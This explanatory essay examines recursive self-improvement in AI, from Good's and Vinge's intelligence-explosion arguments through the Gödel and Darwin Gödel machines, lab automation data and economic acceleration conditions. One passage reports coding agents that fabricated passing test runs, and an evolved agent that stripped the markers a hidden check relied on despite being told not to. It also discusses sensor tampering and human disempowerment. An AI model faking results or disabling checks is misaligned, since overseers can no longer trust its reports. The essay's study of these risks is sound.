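# Self-improving AI, machine ecologies and whether humans can keep up

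## The claim that humans will be left behind

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones. People may do most of the work, only approve each step, or take no part. Since the 1960s some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that this process will produce machines far more capable than any person, and the heads of some large technology companies now agree. Proponents of the fullest form of the argument also predict that the machines will multiply into a population of competing systems that changes too quickly for people to follow, and that people will lose their say over what happens unless they merge with the machines.

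Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, made nearly all of this argument in a few paragraphs of *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American. His laboratories had developed the LSTM, a kind of neural network that by then handled speech recognition on more than two billion phones. He expected AI to reach the level of a small animal within "not so many years", then that of a monkey, then that of a human. He then expected large numbers of "curious" AIs, which earn rewards by inventing and solving new problems of their own instead of imitating human teachers as ordinary systems do. These AIs would quickly improve themselves, up to the limits of physics and computability.

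Schmidhuber thought it unrealistic that a single AI would dominate. He expected a great variety of AIs, each with its own utility function (a formal statement of what a system is trying to maximise). Many of these functions would be generated automatically and would partly conflict. Each AI would have to survive in "rapidly changing niches in AI ecologies". People who copied their minds into computers to join in would have to change beyond recognition to keep up. He concluded that humans would play no significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, but that this was "OK".

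Schmidhuber's evidence is that computing has become about ten times cheaper every five years since the first working program-controlled computer of 1941. He extrapolates this trend to cheap networks the size of a human cortex within 25 years. The trend is evidence about how much computing power machines will have, but the niches and the rivalry are conjecture. His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, since humans could have no part in settling the galaxy and still run their own affairs on Earth.

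### Six links

The argument is easier to test in pieces:

1. Machines improve machines.
2. Progress accelerates as a result.
3. Many systems with different goals compete.
4. These systems act too fast, and think too strangely, for people to follow.
5. Decisions pass from people to the systems.
6. Only people who merge with machines keep any influence.

How far link 1 holds today depends on how much human work it allows. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, points out that AI already does some of the steps in making the next model, which speeds up the whole process, while people do the rest. He finds much less direct evidence that an AI system could design and build a significantly more capable successor on its own.

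Link 2 depends on link 1, but link 1 can hold without link 2. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines may go on improving machines at a steady or falling pace. The argument requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Economists approach this question using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input, with other inputs fixed. Here it would measure, roughly, how much extra progress results from one percent more research effort.

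Link 3 does not depend on the first two. Fifty companies could field rival systems that never improve themselves, and these would form an AI ecology, a population of many different AI systems that compete, cooperate and adapt to one another. Selection could act on them, since variants that people copy or use more become a larger share of the population. Self-improvement would make the niches shift faster. It could also end the ecology if the first system to accelerate outran all the others, so the early links can make Link 3 less likely to hold.

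Link 4 concerns speed and comprehension, and mild versions of both are already familiar. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* in 2017 that the algorithms behind phones, feeds and search engines are "no longer understood by any one person", and that they optimise in ways no human could work out. No one person understands a whole airliner either, yet airlines still manage to operate them. The argument needs the stronger claim that there will be systems no group of people could follow, even with time and good tools.

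Link 5 also does not follow from link 4. People hand decisions to machines they fully understand when the machines are cheaper or make fewer mistakes. They also keep power over experts whose work they cannot follow, because they can dismiss those experts. If link 5 holds, the result is disempowerment, in which people suddenly or gradually lose the ability to influence the decisions that shape their lives.

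Link 6 depends on link 5 and also assumes that merging would preserve a person's influence and that laws, ownership or treaties would not. Merging means any joining of human minds with AI, and ranges from brain-computer interfaces to uploading. A brain-computer interface is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Uploading, which is not possible today, means copying or gradually transferring a person's mind into a computer. Schmidhuber's essay counts against link 6, because if uploaded minds must change beyond recognition to compete, whoever ends up with the influence is hardly the original person.

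A chain of this length is weaker than it seems on a quick read. If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the ones before it hold, the whole chain has a chance of about 26 percent. But some people could still be left behind if one link breaks, because links 3, 4 and 5 could all come true without any self-improvement, through ordinary commerce and delegation.

### Ulam, Good and Vinge

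The oldest part of the claim is the idea that change is accelerating, which at first had nothing to do with intelligent machines. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend. In it he recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam gives the remark one sentence, between passages on von Neumann's worries about the future prestige of science and on his sense of humour.

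The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) says the hard part is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would then cost many times more, and "the baby Newton" only a small percentage more than that. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because he saw link 3, in which several machines might come into conflict, as a danger to avoid.

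The argument that humans will be left behind is usually quoted from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. "Intelligence explosion" still means the runaway growth in machine intelligence that self-improvement might cause, though economists use it more narrowly, for growth without limit in finite time.

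Good's passage doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". Designing one better machine is only one step. An explosion requires the steps to continue and speed up, and the passage doesn't address how hard each new design would be. Many people have since questioned the claim, as Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, acknowledges in his own study of the intelligence explosion. He quotes Good's line that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, but omits the condition that follows, that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Good's paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building the machine early, but a few pages later he allows that the human race might become redundant. He thought the machine's value would be enormous but its "sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative.

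Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Ulam's word "singularity" with Good's argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) concedes that the earlier remark seems to concern normal progress, but he considers intelligence greater than ours to be the essence of the singularity. He supports this by analogy with the gap between animals and humans. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speed would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had met it first, as "an opaque wall across the future", because they could no longer work out what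 would happen next once they assumed minds smarter than their own.

Vinge also supplied much of the rest of the argument. He argued that governments could not stop the development even if they feared it, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought people might take part through closer and closer links with computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He had hoped this would be the safer route, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, partly because a reviewer had warned him that it would create "a rather sinister elite".

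Vinge acknowledged that his prediction could fail if people could not automate the design work behind ever better hardware, because computing power would then level off and the runaway would never start. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date has long passed, but Vinge's range has not yet ended. Good's missed date suggests that he had no reliable way of judging how hard the problem was, though it does not refute the logic.

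### Slower, not understanding, not deciding

"Humans cannot keep up" can mean that humans are slower than machines, that they fail to understand what the machines do, or that they no longer decide what happens. Much of the literature switches between these meanings.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than speed. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. A person with enough time could retrace the work of a weakly superhuman machine, but extra time might not help with a strongly superhuman one.

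The airbag shows that humans can be left behind in one of the three senses without being left behind in the others. Schmidhuber used the example in a November 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, to explain why he expects that many medical decisions will eventually have no human in the loop. An airbag fires when a sensor reading passes a limit, faster than any driver could react. Humans are slower, but they understand the rule, which fits in a sentence, and they chose it in advance. Regulators looked at the statistics, accepted that the device would occasionally kill someone, and made it compulsory because it saved many more.

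Conitzer describes a judge who has plenty of time to rule on bail and sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". The judge signs the order personally, but if the judge would never go against the label, the human decision is a formality for reasons unrelated to slowness. People can also understand something completely and have no say in it, as when they lose a vote.

The remedy depends on why people are falling behind. If AI acts too quickly for them, they can build in delays or settle the rules beforehand. If they can't understand its work, they can ask for better explanations or fall back on verifying that a result is correct, which may be possible without understanding why it is. None of these remedies helps much if people have lost the authority to act on what they find out.

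### Welcome, merging and alarm

People who accept much of this forecast disagree about how to feel about it. Schmidhuber welcomes it. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he told a United Nations summit in June 2017 that an AI civilisation would set its own goals and expand "in a way where humans cannot follow", and that people could find beauty in being part of the process. He doesn't expect people to suffer for it. In the 2024 talk he predicted that the near future would centre on humans, with companies mostly building AI that customers find useful. He said people would go on inventing "luxury jobs" for one another while the AIs left for space, where nearly all the matter and energy is. Those resources give AIs a reason to go to space, but not a reason to leave the Earth alone before they go.

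In 2017 Altman thought some form of merging was "probably our best-case scenario". He defined merging loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. TechRadar reported that in 2025 he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly". Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave similar advice to people who want to stay relevant, at a summit in Dubai covered by Fortune (2017). More recently he has sounded more resigned. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, summarised in Zhao Ying's Chinese-language report *马斯克最新访谈*, he expected AI to pass human intelligence in about five years and thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) took its headline from this attitude.

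Conitzer is alarmed, partly because so little is known about where self-improvement will lead. He writes that it may fizzle out or produce anything from a stronger version of today's AI to minds whose concepts we cannot grasp, and he has not found people who can argue well for one outcome over another. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. The conditions they entered in a spreadsheet ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He took this range as a sign that the members were imagining quite different events.

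Conitzer also examines a premise that Vinge, Schmidhuber, Altman and Musk share, that nobody can stop self-improving AI because somebody else would build it anyway. In his model, two players, who may be companies or countries, each choose whether to start a self-improvement process. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both players. If the damage adds up, starting changes a player's own total by 1 − *r* whatever the other player does, so a selfish player starts whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, whereas each would get zero if both held back. When *r* is between one half and 1, the players are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by starting but both end up worse off than if neither had started. When *r* is above 1, starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish player, and Conitzer reports that most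 people at the October event would put *r* well above 1.

The incentives change if two such processes are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because they either always end in catastrophe or never do. With *r* at 3/2, a player does best to hold back if the other holds back. If the other has started, the player does best to start too, because the damage is coming regardless and starting at least brings the benefit. Both outcomes are stable, and the one in which both start leaves each player with −1/2. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable, each lighting candles because the other does. "They will do it anyway" justifies lighting a candle only if a tenant already expects the other to light one. Conitzer suspects that AI developers have that expectation out of habit, after years in which everyone pushed ahead when the risks were smaller, and he thinks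 they should be able to agree on the safer course.

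## How AI systems improve AI systems

Good did not explain how a machine that designs machines would determine whether a new design was better. Every self-improving system needs a way to do this, because a program that accepts bad changes to itself gets worse and may lose the abilities it needs to undo the damage. The first mathematically rigorous design required a proof that each change was an improvement before making it. Later systems use tests instead. The companies that now use AI to build AI also rely on tests, and people there still make many of the decisions.

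### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself without human help, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. The program starts with two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world, while a proof searcher looks for ways to improve the whole program, including the proof searcher.

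The searcher reasons from a list of axioms. They describe how the hardware behaves at each step, the program's own initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. Typically the utility is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each time step, *t* is the present step, *T* is the last step, and E is the expected value given the information available to the machine. The searcher generates pairs of candidate code and attempted proofs until it finds a proof that switching to the new code now gives higher utility than leaving the old code in place. The machine then runs the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

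While the machine keeps its old code, it also keeps searching, so it will wait for a better rewrite if waiting has the higher expected utility. From this, Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is the best one available, given the machine's initial axioms and search strategy.

The design also tends to preserve the machine's goals. The machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function, and a successor with different goals would normally score lower on that function, so there will rarely be a proof that such a rewrite is useful. But this protects the function as written, including any mistakes in it. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A designer might intend those bits to indicate that a robot has done its job. If the machine could prove that tampering with the sensor would increase its reward, a rewrite that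 made it tamper would count as an improvement.

Nobody has made the Gödel machine practical, because useful proofs are hard to find. Brute-force search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher is more efficient because it tests short programs that write proofs, but that only helps where a short program can produce the proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to pass up some real improvements.

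A worse problem for present-day AI is that nobody can write down adequate axioms. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding assistant that gains a tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly obvious improvement helps depends on the task and on how training shaped the assistant's language model, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the model in another. Schmidhuber's answer to unprovable improvements was that without a proof "humans cannot do much either", but people adopt improvements without proof all the time, by trying them out.

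### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents by trial and error. A coding agent consists of a language model and the program around it, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. The harness supplies instructions, tools for reading and editing files, and a procedure for tackling a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the harness and leaves the model unchanged.

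The system begins with one simple agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring. It analyses the logs of the parent's test runs and proposes one new feature, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. This copy, the child, attempts a set of programming tasks. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. People designed and monitored this loop but did not approve the individual changes.

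Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might have made. For example, the original agent could only view or overwrite whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace short strings. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

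Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out which parts of the design mattered. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so the improved agents never made any. Scores rose early and then levelled off, which is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. In the second, they removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, so a single bad change could hold back everything after it. The archive lets a line of agents continue after a drop in score. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, but the line recovered and overtook all the others.

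The improvements also carried over to models the system had not used during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the original harness scored 19 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5 percent. But the language model still limits what any harness can do, and this system cannot retrain the model. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the result fell short of the best closed-source agents of the time.

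In a side experiment, the researchers had the system try to fix a fault in its agents. When Claude, the model inside the agents, had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run, complete with passing results, instead of running the tests. The agent's code recorded every real use of a tool with special markers, and a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without tampering with the markers. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The imaginary test runs continued because this change only stopped the check from detecting them.

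A search that kept only the top scorer would have kept this agent. Requiring proof would not have helped, because a Gödel machine that used the same score as its utility function could have proved that removing the markers was useful. Both designs depend on the quality of the measure people give them.

### Improving the improver

The 2026 successors mostly change how the system chooses what to build on and what to fix. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the Huxley-Gödel Machine next in the line. Its designers noticed that an agent that codes well does not necessarily have good descendants, so the machine rates each agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. If together they have attempted 200 tasks and solved 90, the agent's rating is 45 percent, regardless of its own score.

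*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that the Darwin Gödel Machine decides what to improve using a procedure that people wrote and the system cannot change. This works for coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code. But learning to write better poetry would not make an agent a better programmer. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes in a single program, which can edit both.

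The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and on designing rewards that train a simulated four-legged robot. Along the way, the hyperagents built their own tools for improvement, such as a record of which changes had helped and a memory of ideas to try next. The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept their improvement procedure fixed. Within 50 rounds, the evolved hyperagents produced graders that scored a median of 0.63, while the original hyperagent made no progress under the same conditions. Moving only the part that proposes changes gave nearly the whole benefit (0.62), while moving only the part that does the task gave little (0.10).

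This is the clearest published case of a system getting better at improving, though a modest one. The graders' starting score of zero overstates the gain, because the first agents failed by giving answers in the wrong format. Given 200 rounds and permission to keep changing everything, hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.61 and those with earlier experience reached 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience gave them a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it led to a higher final score. Zhang and colleagues also note that the language model, the tasks and the evaluation method all stayed fixed, and that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

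A fixed evaluation is a serious limit where no good benchmark exists. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. In each period of the search, one evaluator judges all the agents while candidate replacements are tested on a fixed set of examples with known verdicts, such as human grades or decisions to accept a piece of code. At the end of the period, the best candidate replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher, and the system discards the scores that depended on the old one. Human judgements therefore still determine which evaluator is used, although people no longer write it.

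On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, this method produced a harness with which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1 percent of unseen tasks at its low reasoning setting. The model passed 75.0 percent with a harness from a search with a fixed evaluator, and 68.8 percent with a plain harness. At the high setting, where it reasons for longer, it passed 83.0 percent with the plain harness and 85.7 percent with the evolved one. The evolved harness therefore added about 13 points at the low setting and fewer than 3 at the high setting. On this benchmark at least, a better harness mostly makes up for reasoning that the model could have done itself at a higher cost.

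In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework, from "strong" self-improvement, which raises the ability to improve and could go on without limit. They find that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind. Hyperagents blur the distinction somewhat because they improved the part that proposes changes, but nothing in those experiments suggests that the process could go on without limit.

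### Code, data and division of labour

All these systems improve code. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *From AGI to ASI* that this is one of three routes by which AI can improve AI, and they compare each route to a way humans became more capable. They informally describe ASI, or artificial superintelligence, as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

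Better code and designs are the AI counterpart of genetic evolution in humans. They include new network architectures, training methods, chips and harnesses. AlphaEvolve, for example, is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to chip circuits that went into production. Genes change slowly, so human abilities have grown mainly by other means in recent millennia. AI systems can edit their own designs quickly, so this route could matter much more for them than it did for us.

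AI systems can improve their successors by leaving them better data, much as people pass on knowledge through culture. A textbook saves later readers from working everything out again, and an AI system can likewise leave behind proofs, software, notes and worked solutions. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search looks ahead from them and usually finds something better than the network's first choice. Training then teaches the network to choose those better moves without searching, so the next search starts with better suggestions. The learning method stays the same throughout. Developers can do something similar with language models by letting them think for a long time about a problem and then training the next model on the best answers.

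When developers repeatedly train models on unfiltered output from earlier models, the data becomes less varied and quality declines, a well-known problem that researchers call model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang regard it as a separate obstacle that even a perfect self-improver would face, and they cite work showing that a very small share of polluted data can cause it. Genewein and colleagues accept that naive training on a model's own output leads to a plateau or worse, but they think extra computation and careful selection may yield data good enough to avoid this.

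The disagreement is largely about how well anyone can sort good output from bad. The rules of chess determine who won, and a computer can run code or check a formal proof, but a model grading its own essays has no comparable outside check. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their own reasoning, and often made their answers worse. Today's models are much stronger, but they still need a reliable way to tell whether their output is good. The data route should therefore work best in mathematics and programming, two of the skills AI research needs most.

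Division of labour is the last of the three. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with every physics book at hand. Specialists produce more with the same resources, and a group can use the surplus to support more specialists. AI agents might benefit from specialising in the same way, but there is little evidence for this so far. Genewein and colleagues observe that the "specialists" in today's groups of agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions. Such groups are often faster because many agents work at once, not because each has become better at something. The researchers leave open whether division of labour will play a major part.

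### Inside the laboratories

Weak versions of these loops are already running in AI companies, though the "self" that improves is an organisation of people and models rather than a single program that rewrites itself. In February 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it called "instrumental in creating itself". In *Creation Myth*, an article for the news site Futurism, Landymore asked whether this was the long-awaited start of recursive self-improvement and answered "Not quite." OpenAI's fuller account, quoted in FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), describes Codex speeding up research projects that had taken months or years across the whole company.

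The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers in other research overestimated how much AI helped them.

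According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time by mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. These figures measure how heavily researchers rely on AI, not how much faster the research goes, because an agent that runs for eight hours may accomplish a great deal or nothing.

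Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still giving correct results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. Comparisons between models, or between models and people, are more reliable because they all start from the same code.

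Anthropic also asked a team of Claude agents to work on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores range from 0 percent, if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23 percent after about a week. The agents scored 97 percent, using about 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computing, or roughly $22 an hour. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

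That experiment had a clear goal and a numerical score. Much of research consists of deciding what to try next without either, and the evidence that AI can do this is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in its records when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the human's was better. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time.

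These were moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers choose badly in a share *p* of their decisions, the model wins 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of all the contests, which is more than half only when *p* is above about 0.68. On these figures, the model's overall judgement is better only if the researcher chooses badly more than about two-thirds of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent does suggest progress, because every model faced the same 129 cases.

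OpenAI's data also indicate that people still direct most of the work. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record is not due to the agents alone. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

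Some people at these companies expect the human part to disappear altogether. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is unconvinced. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he grants that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine improve parts of their own machinery, but considers this "a radically different achievement" from a process that sustains itself without people. He compares it to research on the origin of life, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also doubts that optimising for a goal people have set can produce a new conceptual framework, arguing that no one can say what score a machine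 should have maximised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

Anthropic answers this kind of objection by saying that AI seldom advances through such discoveries. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at much of that work. This fairly describes recent AI research, but it doesn't answer Klainerman's point about autonomy, since a laboratory that needs a new idea from a person every few years is not running by itself. Such a laboratory could still move much faster between ideas.

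## When self-improvement accelerates and when it stalls

A laboratory can speed up once and then stay at its new pace. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, and each faster generation of chips makes those computers better at designing the next. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described this loop in 2010. The loop involves hundreds of people, and it didn't lead to runaway improvement. Intel and Google both grew more slowly in percentage terms as they got larger. A company's growth is only a rough guide to its technical progress, but the example shows why AI helping to build AI isn't enough to establish that progress will keep accelerating. That help also has to outweigh whatever slows progress down.

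### The acceleration condition

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong that is. In their baseline model, people and AI systems improve algorithms together, while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. The model has three main quantities:

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability.
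- *Ȧ* is new algorithmic progress, meaning the rate at which *A* is rising.
- *C* is the capability of the AI systems.

Progress accelerates if the percentage growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A*, rises as *A* rises. This happens when a 1 percent increase in *A* raises *Ȧ* by more than 1 percent, meaning that the total elasticity of *Ȧ* with respect to *A* exceeds 1. If *Ȧ* rises by less than 1 percent, the growth rate falls.

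That total has two parts. Past progress directly changes how hard the next improvement is, because it supplies better tools but also uses up the easy ideas. The elasticity ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) measures the net result. Past progress also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. A 1 percent rise in *A* raises *C* by ε(*C*, *A*) percent, and each percent of *C* raises *Ȧ* by ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) percent, so the effect through AI is the product of these two elasticities. Adding the parts gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

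ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

In an invented example, the direct elasticity is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in capability brings 0.5 percent more new progress, and a 1 percent gain in efficiency brings 0.8 percent more capability. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth slows. If AI is more useful in research and the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the sum is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and growth accelerates. The table shows how long ten doublings of *A*, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the elasticities stayed constant and the first doubling took one year.

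| Case | Sum | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.4 | 42 years | 122 years |
| Weaker loop | 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| Exactly at the threshold | 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| Stronger loop | 1.12 | 6 months | 7 years |

The weaker loop never becomes self-sustaining, but it still produces in 20 years what would otherwise take more than a century, so "fizzles" is a slightly misleading word for it.

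The condition shows exactly where Good's argument is weak. A machine that can design better machines makes the product larger than zero, but that alone doesn't make the sum larger than 1. Economists have found that the direct elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so the loop through AI must make up the difference for the sum to exceed 1.

With a sum of 1.12, each doubling takes about 8 percent less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 12.5 years, at which point *A* would be infinite. This is the intelligence explosion in the economists' narrow sense, and it is partly a product of the mathematics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such an explosion requires the generation time, the time for one trip around the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. But developers have to train a model before it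 can help with the next one. If training and testing always take at least a week, there are only finitely many rounds before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. *A* therefore stays finite, though it may still grow faster than exponentially.

Because of this, Ord also warns against relying on a current measurement to settle the matter. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but it could later fall, and one below 1 could later rise.

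### Fifteen percent and nine percent

To estimate where AI stands, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three terms whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. On the estimates they use, both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The other two terms are how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency and how much research effort rises with capability.

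Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Across past models, a 1 percent increase in training compute goes with about 0.065 points on this index, so ten times the compute goes with about 15 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself when each 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1 percent, which is about 15 percent per full point.

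Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The comparison figure of 9 percent covers a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Cunningham and colleagues compare those 16 points with the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's researchers later estimated for themselves, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, output would have grown more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

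Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it describes staff output rather than the whole research process, which also depends on computing power. It also came from a poll about Mythos Preview, which is not the model that the 16 points come from. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests the agents had become much more valuable, but it also means research effort was growing faster than assumed in the calibration, which would lower the return to research.

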